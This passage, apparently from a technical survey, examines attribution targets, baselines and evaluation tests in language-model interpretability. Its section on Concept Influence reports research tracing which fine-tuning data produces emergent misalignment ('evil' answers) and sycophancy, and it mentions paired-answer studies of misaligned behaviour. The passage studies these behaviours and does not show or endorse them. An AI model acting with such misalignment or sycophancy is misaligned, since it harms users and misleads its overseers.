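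Liu and colleagues also compared the three targets with older methods on the token-replacement test described earlier, using six models on both story completion and translation. Four of the 12 combinations are below, with zeros as the replacement. The figures summarise the drop in the right word's log-probability, so higher is better:

| Model and task | Better of integrated gradients and gradient times input | Semantic | Fisher | Temperature |
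|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, story | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, story | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.41 | 1.55 |
| Gemma-3 4B, story | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | 1.34 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.99 |

The better of Fisher and Temperature Scope in each combination significantly beat both established methods in 10 of the 12 combinations, but neither reached 10 on its own. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients won on translation with Gemma-3 4B.

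The choice of target explains only part of this result. On the story task with LLaMA-3.2 3B and Gemma-3 4B, Semantic Scope achieves most of the gain with the same logit as the established methods. With Qwen, the gain comes from the new targets.

Targets with no chosen token do surprisingly well on a test about one particular token. Liu and colleagues suggest that the context that moves the whole distribution is also what the likely predictions depend on most. Another possible reason is that the test measures log-probability, while all the single-token methods explain a raw logit, which can include shifts that do not affect the prediction. Running the same test with log-probability or log-odds as the target would show whether a whole-distribution target is needed.

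### The log-probability of an answer

A language model's probability for an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. The log-probability is therefore a sum:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This target is a single differentiable number, so any of the usual methods can explain it. The answer must already exist, and the model processes it token by token without generating any text, so the attribution explains why this exact text was likely.

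The summed log-probability grows in magnitude with the length of the answer, and so do attributions. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −2 for a 20-token answer and −21 for a 200-token answer. An instruction to write formally might add 0.05 to the log-probability of every token, which comes to 1 over 20 tokens and 10 over 200. In the longer answer, the instruction would outrank a fact that adds 4 to the log-probability of the one token that gives the answer its meaning. Dividing by the length $T$ puts long and short answers on the same scale, but the instruction still outranks the fact in the longer answer because both attributions are divided by the same number.

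Wording causes a similar problem. "No" and "No, it was late" express the same judgement, but the second also involves choices of grammar, punctuation and phrasing. When the target is the whole answer, the attribution reflects the reasons for those choices as well as the reasons for the judgement.

Subtracting the log-probability of a second answer to the same prompt removes much of this:

$$\log P(y^{+} \mid x) - \log P(y^{-} \mid x)$$

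Suppose a prompt says "Reply in a full sentence", states that a report arrived two days late, and asks whether it was on time. The contributions to each answer's log-probability might be:

| Target | "Reply in a full sentence" | "two days late" |
|---|---|---|
| "No, the report was late." | 6 | 3 |
| "Yes, the report was on time." | 6 | −2 |
| Difference | 0 | 5 |

The instruction dominates the first answer's score but has no effect on the choice between the two answers.

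The cancellation is exact only for tokens before the answers diverge, because their contexts are the same. After "No" and "Yes", even the identical words "the report was" have different contexts, so their contributions may not cancel completely. If one answer is long and the other short, much of the length effect remains. The best pairs therefore match in length and style and differ only in the behaviour under study. The steering method *GRAINS* used a target of this kind, and OpenAI has used paired answers to study misaligned behaviour.

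### Integrated Policy Gradient

A correct answer can be worded in thousands of ways, and no single text represents them all. Correctness is not differentiable, because a checker returns only 1 or 0. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, avoid this problem by using the policy gradient, a standard tool of reinforcement learning.

Let $R(y)$ be the reward for an answer and $a$ the activations to be scored. The expected reward is

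$$J(a) = \sum_y P(y \mid x; a)\, R(y)$$

Since $\nabla P = P\, \nabla \log P$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_a J = \mathbb{E}_y\big[R(y)\, \nabla_a \log P(y \mid x; a)\big]$$

The reward is now only a weight, so the checker need not be differentiable. The probabilities of all answers always add up to 1, so the average of $\nabla_a \log P$ is zero. Subtracting a constant from every reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but it can greatly reduce the noise. The reward minus such a constant is called the advantage. Li and colleagues sample a group of answers to each question and use

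$$A(y) = \frac{R(y) - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG) adds a path from a baseline activation $a'$ to the actual one. The score of neuron or latent $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IPG}_i = \sum_t (a_{t,i} - a'_{t,i}) \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_y\left[A(y)\, \frac{\partial \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\, a' + \alpha(a - a'))}{\partial a_{t,i}}\right] d\alpha$$

The method has two baselines. The activation baseline $a'$ is zero, and the reward baseline is the group's mean.

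Li and colleagues prove that the scores add up to the change in expected reward between the baseline and the actual activations. That proof requires new answers from the altered model at every point on the path, and the method exists partly to avoid sampling those. If the original answers are reused, the scores instead add up to the change in

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} A(y_n) \log P(y_n \mid x)$$

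where $N$ is the number of sampled answers. With one right and one wrong answer, the advantages are +1 and −1, and this target is half the difference between the two log-probabilities. IPG is then the paired-answer method from above, with the checker deciding which answer counts as good.

### Results and sampling noise

Li and colleagues ranked neurons in the residual stream of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, then multiplied the activations of the top ones by a constant to see whether accuracy rose. They also tested a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The other attribution methods explained the summed log-probability of sampled answers. The table gives the Qwen model's accuracy in percent on four benchmarks, from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to graduate-level science (GPQA):

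| How the neurons were chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 82.4 | 63.0 | 10.0 | 24.8 |
| At random | 82.9 | 63.2 | 16.7 | 26.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 82.9 | 64.4 | 13.3 | 29.3 |
| Neuron Shapley | 83.5 | 64.8 | 13.3 | 30.3 |
| AttnLRP | 83.6 | 64.0 | 16.7 | 28.3 |
| IPG | 84.6 | 65.8 | 20.0 | 33.3 |

IPG came first on every benchmark, but most of its leads are small. On AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, it beat randomly chosen neurons by one question.

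Removing latents had a much larger effect. Setting the top IPG latents to zero cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.0% to 28.8%, while removing random ones cut it to 59.8%. A score for general instruction-following fell only slightly, from 12.1 to 10.8.

Li and colleagues also zeroed random groups of neurons and recorded which groups reduced correctness the most when zeroed. The top 5% of neurons from this test had a 30.5% overlap with IPG's top 5%, compared with 9.1% for integrated gradients and 6.4% for a random choice. But the test uses the same target and zero baseline as IPG, whereas integrated gradients explained log-probability, so part of the gap may come from the match in target.

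The path made a modest difference. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 65.8% with the full method and 64.6% with only the gradient at the actual activations.

The choice of reward mattered more on some benchmarks. When the reward only checked whether answers were right or wrong, accuracy on GPQA was 26.8%, no better than with random neurons. When a separate reward model graded the answers, accuracy was 35.4%. Attribution with a length-based reward identified neurons that control how long the model reasons.

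Groups of three or five answers make the estimates noisy. If a model answers a question correctly nine times in ten, all the answers in a group of three will get the same grade 73% of the time, and in a group of five 59% of the time. With a right-or-wrong reward, every advantage in such a group is zero, so the question contributes nothing. When the grades differ and the only wrong answer opens with an unusual phrase, the components behind that phrase can get a negative score even if the phrase did not cause the error. Averaging over many questions reduces this noise. On GSM8K, accuracy after scaling the chosen components was 82.8% when Li and colleagues used one question to choose them, 83.2% with 20 questions and 83.5% with 50, and it was no higher with 500.

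A random-noise activation baseline missed most of the neurons that the model needed, but this showed only when the chosen neurons were weakened. Weakening them reduced accuracy to between 10% and 22% with the zero and mean activation baselines, but only to 78.2% with the noise baseline. Amplifying them gave similar accuracy with all three baselines, at 84.6% for zero, 84.5% for the mean and 84.0% for noise.

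### Reward-model scores

Many developers train language models with a reward model, a second network that learns from human preferences to grade answers. Its score is an easy target because it is already a single number. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) adapts direct logit attribution to this score. In a typical reward model the score is $r = w_r^{\top} h + b$, where $h$ is the hidden state at the answer's last token. As with a token's logit, an attention layer or MLP with output $C_i$ contributes $w_r^{\top} C_i$ if the final normalisation stays fixed. To compare a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, the user can subtract one answer's contributions from the other's.

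Nadaf applied this to two open reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, on about 695 pairs of answers. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 96% of the pairs in each category listed. But the contributions did not predict what patching would find. These are the three largest components by each measure, for one Skywork pair about helpfulness:

| Measure | Largest | Second | Third |
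|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | MLP 31: 5.60 | MLP 30: 1.90 | MLP 29: 0.91 |
| Effect of patching | MLP 0: 30.31 | MLP 1: 11.53 | Attention 0: 6.09 |

Across three such pairs, the average rank correlation between components' contributions and their patching effects was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy in the late layers. The measures also differ because contributions capture only direct effects, while patching captures total effects. In addition, the contributions come from the last token alone, whereas patching replaced a component's output at every token with its output on the other answer. In the earliest layers, this nearly replaces the words of the answer, so a large effect there is unsurprising.

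Nadaf writes that a language model trained on a faulty reward model inherits its preferences "exactly", but later leaves open whether edits to a reward model would carry over to a model trained on it. Exact inheritance is doubtful because training uses only the reward model's scores on answers the language model produces. Two reward models could give all those answers the same scores, one based on length and the other on thoroughness. They would train the same language model, even though their attributions would differ. One reward model can also produce different language models from different starting points, because each starting model produces different answers.

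The score of a single answer contains parts that never affect training. Suppose a reward model adds 5 points to every answer whenever the prompt mentions medicine. Attributing one answer's score would credit the word "medicine" with those 5 points, but they don't change the comparison between two answers to that prompt, or any advantage computed by subtracting a group mean. The 5 points are like a shift common to all the logits, and taking the difference between two answers' scores removes them.

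An attribution can explain the trained language model only if it runs through that model's own activations. IPG does this when a reward model grades the answers. IPG treats each answer's reward score as a fixed weight and assigns attribution to the parts of the language model that made highly rated answers more likely than poorly rated ones.

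## Probe scores and internal concepts as targets

The targets covered so far all depend on a model's output, but a model can represent something that its output never shows. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that quotes a toxic message from a harassment report and continues with "The platform". The model may predict the harmless word "removed". Attributing that word's logit explains why the model predicted it, but explaining how the model recognised the message as toxic requires a target inside the model.

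A linear probe supplies one. The probe is a direction $\theta$ in the space of activations, and its score is the dot product

$$S(x_\ell) = \theta^{\top} x_\ell$$

where $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and one token position. A logit has the same form, with the token's output vector $w$ in place of $\theta$. As in direct logit attribution, a latent that writes the direction $d$ contributes in proportion to $\theta^{\top} d$ for the probe score and $w^{\top} d$ for the logit, so it can matter a great deal for one target and not at all for the other.

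The usual attribution methods then apply. The gradient of the score with respect to $x_\ell$ is $\theta$, and backpropagation carries it to earlier latents, attention heads and words, while anything after layer $\ell$ receives zero attribution.

### Choosing the direction, layer and position

Using a probe score or internal concept as the target requires several choices that a logit target fixes automatically. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) defines each of its directions by the choice of label, token position, construction method and model component.

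The label depends on contrast data, meaning texts with and without the concept. Palit and colleagues used 5,000 texts of each kind and took the difference between their average activations at the last token, scaled to length 1:

$$\theta = \frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{\lVert \mu^+ - \mu^- \rVert}$$

They did this for four concepts in Gemma-2-2B:

| Concept | Texts with the concept | Texts without it | Layer chosen | Probe accuracy |
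|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxic sentences | The same sentences, reworded politely | 22 | 90.0% |
| Sentiment | Positive film reviews | Negative film reviews | 21 | 80.1% |
| Reasoning | Questions that combine several facts | Questions that need one fact | 15 | 87.6% |
| Truthfulness | True statements | False statements | 14 | 88.2% |

Anything that separates the two groups of texts can become part of the direction, whether or not it belongs to the concept.

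Palit and colleagues chose the layer where the average probe score of the positive texts rises most steeply, as long as the probe's accuracy there is close to its peak. They did not choose by accuracy alone because the residual stream carries information forward, so a probe can detect toxicity many layers after the model first does. A weakness of their rule is that the residual stream usually grows in magnitude with depth, which can raise the score even if the model has computed nothing new about the concept.

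A probe score also needs a baseline, because a score of zero has no special meaning. The probes in this experiment classify a text by whether its score is above the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If toxic sentences score 100 on average and their polite versions score 80, most of the 100 has nothing to do with toxicity. Subtracting the score of a matched prompt removes the shared part and leaves $\theta^{\top}(x_\ell - x'_\ell)$. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses such matched pairs, in which one prompt asks whether A causes B and the other whether B causes A.

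### Concept-Targeted Attribution

Palit and colleagues call their method Concept-Targeted Attribution. For each prompt they built two attribution graphs, one with the probe score as its target and one with the next token's logit. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers. After pruning each graph to the latents that account for 80% of the influence, they removed either the latents found by only one target or those found by both. The table gives the average probe score, with the share of prompts whose top next token changed in brackets:

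| Concept | Nothing removed | Probe-only latents removed | Logit-only latents removed | Shared latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

For toxicity, removing the roughly 190 probe-only latents cut the score by more than half and changed no next tokens. Removing the roughly 350 logit-only latents changed every next token but barely moved the score.

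The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only latents lowered the score by only 12 points and changed a quarter of the next tokens, while removing the shared latents eliminated almost all of the score. Palit and colleagues suggest that the model uses some of the same mechanisms to check a fact and to generate text.

The reasoning probe gave a negative score on every test prompt. Palit and colleagues interpret this as the absence of a reasoning signal at the last token, so they count the rise from −21.4 to −16.4 as a weakening of the representation. But the probe's decision threshold is not zero, so a negative score alone does not show that the concept is absent. Comparing the score with the averages of the two training groups would settle whether it is.

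On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the logit-only latents changed every next token for all four concepts and hardly affected the probe scores. Removing the probe-only latents changed no next tokens, but its effect on the scores was less consistent:

- The toxicity score fell from 0.43 to −0.10, as expected. Removing the shared latents, however, raised it to 0.67.
- The sentiment score went from −0.47 to 2.40. Palit and colleagues describe this as a reduction in magnitude, but the magnitude grew about fivefold.
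- The truthfulness score did not change. That probe was only 55% accurate, barely better than guessing, and its graph had only about 11 latents of its own.

### How separate the two sets of latents are

Roughly half of the latents in Gemma's probe graphs also appeared in its logit graphs, so Palit and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that "knowing and saying" use distinct circuits. For toxicity and truthfulness, removing the shared latents lowered the probe score more than removing the probe-only ones did.

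The selection of latents also makes some separation likely. A latent is in the probe-only group because it had little estimated influence on the next token in the logit graph, so removing it should rarely change that token. A logit-only latent after the probed layer cannot affect the probe score. The experiment does show that these estimates hold up when the latents are removed, which is a useful check because the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed.

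Two further checks would make the result more convincing. The first is to remove an equal number of random latents. The logit-only groups in Gemma were about two to four times as large as the probe-only groups, and removing that many latents might change the next token regardless of which ones were chosen. The second is to measure the effect on later tokens, because a representation of toxicity might affect a refusal several words later. The sample was also small, at 50 prompts per concept, and some conditions probably used fewer, since some published percentages, such as 25% and 67%, are impossible with exactly 50 prompts.

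### What the probes detect

The probe graphs also help show what a probe detects. For toxicity, two latents in the model's first layer carried most of the signal. One fires on insults about a person's intelligence, and the other fires on expletives and slurs. The data pairs each toxic sentence with a polite version. Palit and colleagues argue that this isolates the intent to harm, but the polite versions leave out these insults, expletives and slurs, so a probe that detects rude words can do well on this data.

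The other probes had similar problems. The most informative latent for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases and fired about equally on positive and negative reviews, so it seems to respond to film reviews rather than opinions. One latent appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and none of the single-fact prompts. It fires on comparisons such as "formal or casual", which are part of the questions' wording. For truthfulness, the informative latents included one for place names and one for claims written like news reports.

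A probe's accuracy on similar data would not show any of this. Checking what the probe has learned would be especially important for safety-relevant concepts such as deception, which are hard to label reliably.

Palit and colleagues also used 35 measurements of a graph's structure to predict how accurate the probe at that layer would be, with a rank correlation of 0.91 on Gemma. Layers with accurate probes tended to have their influence concentrated in fewer latents. On Llama, the overall correlation was 0.81, but it fell to 0.34 within individual concepts, with a confidence interval that included zero.

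### Latents that detect and latents that control

Using a probe score as the target shows how a direction became active, but later layers may not use that direction. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives latents in Gemma 2 two scores, both based on the tokens that a latent's direction promotes when projected directly onto the vocabulary. The input score measures how often the latent fires on those tokens, and the output score measures how much amplifying the latent promotes them in the model's output.

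Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. One in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" (input score 0.82), but amplifying it had almost no useful effect (output score 0.000005). Another in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write about hair. High input scores were typical of the first half of the network, and high output scores were typical of the last third. Latents in between scored low on both, perhaps because only concepts that correspond to particular tokens can score highly.

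Selecting latents by output score made steering more effective. On a standard benchmark, selection raised the steering score for Gemma-2-9B from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their results with the lower scores that the benchmark's creators published for sparse autoencoders.

Probe directions can also fail to control a model. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes detected hallucinations, but steering along their directions corrected none of them. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found a similar result in a model that controls a robot. Removing a latent chosen for its link to a concept left the success rate at 93%, while removing one chosen for its correlation with the robot's movements lowered it by 14 percentage points.

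### Why a correlation does not predict an effect

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) illustrates this gap with two activations that are always equal, like the two features in the earlier Shapley example. The model uses only one of the activations. A probe that predicts the output from the unused activation has a slope of 1, but changing that activation has no effect on the output.

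Each of Guo and colleagues' probes predicts the log-probability of the model's answer from the activity of one latent, rather than classifying a concept. Across four models, the median effect estimated from gradients was only 3% to 5% of the size the probe implied. When the researchers steered the models by small amounts, the real effects closely matched the gradient estimates, but at five times a latent's highest observed activation, the estimates were no longer reliable for most latents.

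They also removed single latents and checked whether the output changed in the predicted direction. The gradients were right in 91% to 97% of cases with a measurable effect, and the probes in 17% to 35%. The probes covered only the last token, where many of the latents were inactive, so they often predicted zero. Because a prediction of zero counted as an error, the low figures don't mean that the probes usually predicted the wrong direction.

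This result is a warning about $\theta$ itself. It does not undermine the scores in a Concept-Targeted Attribution graph, because those scores come from gradients. To check whether the model's output depends on the direction, a researcher can compute a second attribution, $\theta^{\top} \partial F / \partial x_\ell$, where $F$ is an output target such as a logit difference. This gives the effect of a small step along $\theta$, which the researcher should confirm by steering or ablation.

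The answer can differ from prompt to prompt. In Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, the output target is the total probability of the tokens that express a concept. If $v$ is a small step in activation space, $J$ converts it into changes in the logits, and $r$ is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others, then the change in that total is approximately

$$\sigma_p(Jv)\; \sigma_p(r)\; \mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

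The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation weight each token by its probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the step changes the logits relative to one another. The second, responsiveness, is $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, where $P$ is the concept's total probability, so it is small when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain to appear. The third, alignment, is positive if the step favours the concept's tokens and negative if it disfavours them.

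Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make the model express the concept less. Responsiveness might help explain why removing the toxicity latents changed no next tokens. If toxic words were already very unlikely to come next, weakening the representation of toxicity could hardly affect them.

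They also found that directions from differences in means, the kind that Palit and colleagues used, had 26% more capacity than ordinary linear probes. To improve the probes, Shafran and Geva restricted them to the 128 dimensions with the most capacity. This improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, but lowered detection accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4%. The restricted probes often did only about as well as the simpler differences in means.

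A direction that does control its concept may also affect other concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) labelled sentences by voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most latents were sensitive to only one of these concepts. But when the researchers steered the best latent for each concept, its combined effect on the other concepts was, on average, larger than its effect on the intended one.

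They then used a probe's output at the final layer as an attribution target and chose the latents with the highest gradient times activation. Steering these latents had a much stronger effect on the target concept but was slightly less selective. This follows from the choice of target, since a latent scores highly if it raises the probe's output, whatever its side effects.

### Tracing a concept to training data

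A concept direction can also serve as the target when a researcher wants to know which training examples caused a behaviour. An influence function estimates how a target $\phi$ would change if training gave slightly more weight to one example $z$:

$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\omega} \phi^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_{\omega} L(z)$$

Here $\omega$ stands for the model's parameters, $L(z)$ is the loss on the example, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Usually $\phi$ is the loss on one test answer. This tends to pick out training examples that share words with the answer, even if they have little to do with the behaviour. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use the activation along a concept direction $v$ instead:

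$$\phi = v^{\top} a_\ell(x_{\text{test}})$$

The test text still matters because the gradient depends on it. Kowal and colleagues used answers sampled from the fine-tuned model and averaged over the five that showed the trait most strongly.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. The four data sets contained biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems, each mixed with an equal number of harmless examples. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom of the ranking, retrained the model and had another model rate how "evil" its answers were.

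For Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence was the best of four methods on all four data sets when the trait was "evil". Training on only the highest-ranked 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on the whole set. With insecure code, the full set gave a score of about 1 out of 100, and the selected examples gave roughly ten times that. For sycophancy, a method that needs less compute did best on the opinions and medical data.

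Concept Influence takes as long as an ordinary influence function, so Kowal and colleagues also derived two approximations. Both replace the gradients of the parameters with activations on a training prompt $x$ and its answer $y$:

| Method | Score of a training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Full formula, with the loss on a test answer as target | 1,161 s |
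| Concept Influence | Full formula, with the concept activation as target | 1,170 s |
| Projection Difference | $v^{\top}[a(x, y) - a(x, y')]$ | 142 s |
| Vector Filter | $v^{\top} a(x, y)$ | 57 s |

The times for the first two methods leave out the slow step of computing $H^{-1}$. Projection Difference uses $y'$, the model's answer before fine-tuning, as its baseline. Vector Filter has an implicit baseline of zero and can give a high score to an example that resembles what the model already writes, even though training on it would change little. On the maths data, where the training examples look nothing like the "evil" answers in the test, Vector Filter sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples.

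Vector Filter, the method that needs the least compute, did best on ordinary training data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on conversations written by volunteers, about 2% to 3% of which were toxic. Training on all the data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8.

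## How tests of attribution depend on the same choices

Nobody has a verified account of what a trained network relies on, so researchers usually test an attribution by changing the parts it ranks highest and measuring what happens to the output. This test needs its own target to measure and baseline to replace those parts, so a method can do well simply because it uses the same target and baseline as the test.

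### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test replaces an image's pixels with a baseline, starting with the highest-scoring pixel, and records the model's output after each step. If $u_{1:i}$ are the top $i$ of $d$ pixels and $\Pi(x, u)$ is the image with the pixels $u$ replaced, the score is

$$\text{Deletion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} F\big(\Pi(x, u_{1:i})\big)$$

In a deletion test, a low score is good because it means the output fell early. An insertion test starts from the baseline image and restores the top pixels first, so a high score is good.

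Even a linear model can give a different winner for each baseline. Take $F = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 4), where the output is 7:

| Replacement values | Deletion score if $x_1$ goes first | Deletion score if $x_2$ goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros, (0, 0) | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Averages, (0, 3) | 4 + 3 = 7 | 6 + 3 = 9 |

Gradient times input gives $x_1$ a score of 3 and $x_2$ a score of 4, so the test removes $x_2$ first, and this method does better when the test replaces features with zeros. Integrated gradients from the averages gives scores of 3 and 1, so the test removes $x_1$ first, and this method does better when the test replaces features with their averages. In a linear model, replacing a feature with its baseline value lowers the output by exactly the feature's score from that baseline, as the loan-default test showed for averages. Integrated gradients therefore always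 does best when it uses the same baseline as the test.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient times input, integrated gradients and two masking methods are all optimal when the test replaces removed features with zeros. It also claims that plain gradients are optimal when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, but that proof has a sign error. Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so removing the features with the smallest weights first gives the lowest deletion score. The paper's broader point still holds, because the best order of removal depends only on the weights when the test adds this noise, but on weight times value when it uses zeros.

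### Results on photographs

Picard and colleagues then ran deletion tests on ResNet50, an image classifier, with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They used 11 baselines, including single colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The methods' ranking changed so much with the baseline that a researcher could choose a baseline to favour a particular method. Deletion tests were just as unreliable on a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier.

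Insertion gave a steadier ranking on ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues don't consider it more trustworthy. They measured how unusual each altered image was by comparing its activations with those of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly realistic images. They suggest that insertion gives the highest score to whichever method makes the image look familiar again in the fewest steps.

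An earlier proposal was to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more stable ranking of attribution methods. In a test of 12 methods with 10 baselines, the ranking still depended on the baseline. The original tests had used only baselines that remove little information.

### Removing information without making strange images

A good baseline for these tests should remove information and keep the image realistic. Picard and colleagues found that existing baselines that do better at one do worse at the other. ResNet50 also confidently assigned classes to several images made up entirely of baseline values, so an image that looks empty to a person can still give the model evidence for a class.

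Replacing deleted pixels with a generative model's output keeps the picture realistic but can restore the evidence that the test removed. In one example, a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, and when the test deletes the snow, the generator fills the area with new snow. In another, the generator rebuilt nearly the same picture whether the attribution had selected random pixels or a coherent region, so both attributions would get similar deletion scores.

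Picard and colleagues propose making a baseline for each model by searching for an image that brings the activations just before the output layer to zero, while keeping the strength of each spatial frequency at its average for the data set. For ResNet50, this image balanced realism and removal better than the fixed baselines did. But the search must be repeated for every network and may not find the best image. Zero activations also leave the output layer's constant terms, which can favour some classes. A better balance also does not show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

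*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tested attributions on 1,000 correctly classified photographs by replacing the pixels with the highest attribution scores with either the average or a blurred version. Integrated gradients with a blurred baseline did especially well when the test also blurred the pixels, a sign that the baseline and the test shared assumptions. The article raises the question of whether a uniform-noise baseline would do even better if the test used uniform noise. When the test instead replaced a box around the centre of the heatmap, every baseline did only slightly better than random scores, perhaps because most photographs have their subject in the middle.

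Sturmfels and colleagues doubt that such tests can settle which baseline is best. The output may drop because important pixels are gone or because the altered image is unlike those the model was trained on. One remedy is to remove the pixels from the training images too and retrain the model, but this can make a correct attribution look wrong. If two features carry the same information and the original model uses only one, the retrained model can switch to the other and do just as well.

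### Circuit faithfulness

Tests of circuits inside language models have the same problem. A researcher keeps the circuit, ablates everything else and measures how much of the behaviour remains. This share is the circuit's faithfulness. The best-known circuit is the one for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where the target is the logit difference between the two names. Its discoverers reported a faithfulness of 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, changed one detail of the test at a time:

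| Original test | Change | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ablates whole components | Ablates the connections between them | Much higher |
| Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Lower |
| Keeps the circuit only at certain tokens | Keeps it at those tokens or ablates components at every token, ignoring position | Lower |
| Few reference prompts for the mean | More reference prompts | Higher |
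| Divides the average logit differences | Averages the percentage for each prompt | Much higher |

The median score was well over 100% when the test used connections and specific token positions, the combination that best matches how the discoverers described the circuit. A score above 100% means the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

The order of averaging and dividing matters because some prompts have a logit difference close to zero. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 85%, but dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Miller and colleagues found prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average score and still match the full model poorly on individual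 prompts.

The baseline can set the lowest point of the scale, as it does for a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gives about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resample ablation gives 0%, because the replacement activations come from an athlete in a different sport and push the model towards that sport.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Mean ablation over similar sentences tests only how the circuit chooses between names, while under zero ablation the circuit must also make the model predict a name at all.

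### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fix many of these details so that researchers can compare methods. The earlier comparison of Matryoshka Attribution with other methods used the circuit part of this benchmark, which assigns every prompt a fixed matched prompt for the ablation. Faithfulness is

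$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(\mathcal{M}) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $\mathcal{M}$ the full model and $\emptyset$ the model with everything ablated. The benchmark measures $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and summarises the results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR), the score in that earlier comparison, is the average of $f$ over circuit sizes. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average of $|1 - f|$, and lower is better. CPR rewards finding the parts that help the right answer, while CMD also requires the parts that work against it.

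A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the test. For indirect object identification, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. But Mueller and colleagues still had to choose a target and a matched prompt for the benchmark, and they acknowledge that both help define the task.

The latest results show how much the choice of summary metric matters. In 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues reported that Matryoshka Attribution led the official ranking with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1, so the winning circuits exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer and are not faithful copies of it. Their average CMD must be at least about 4.6, while random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7.

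CPR also gives large circuits most of the weight, because it averages over circuit size on a linear scale. Half of that scale covers circuits with 50% to 100% of the model. A random ranking still scores about 0.25 because its $f$ rises from about 0 to 1 over that range.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Deletion tests and circuit scores measure what happens when parts are removed. Users often have other questions, such as whether a slightly higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that integrated gradients and SHAP can fail to do better than guessing on such questions.

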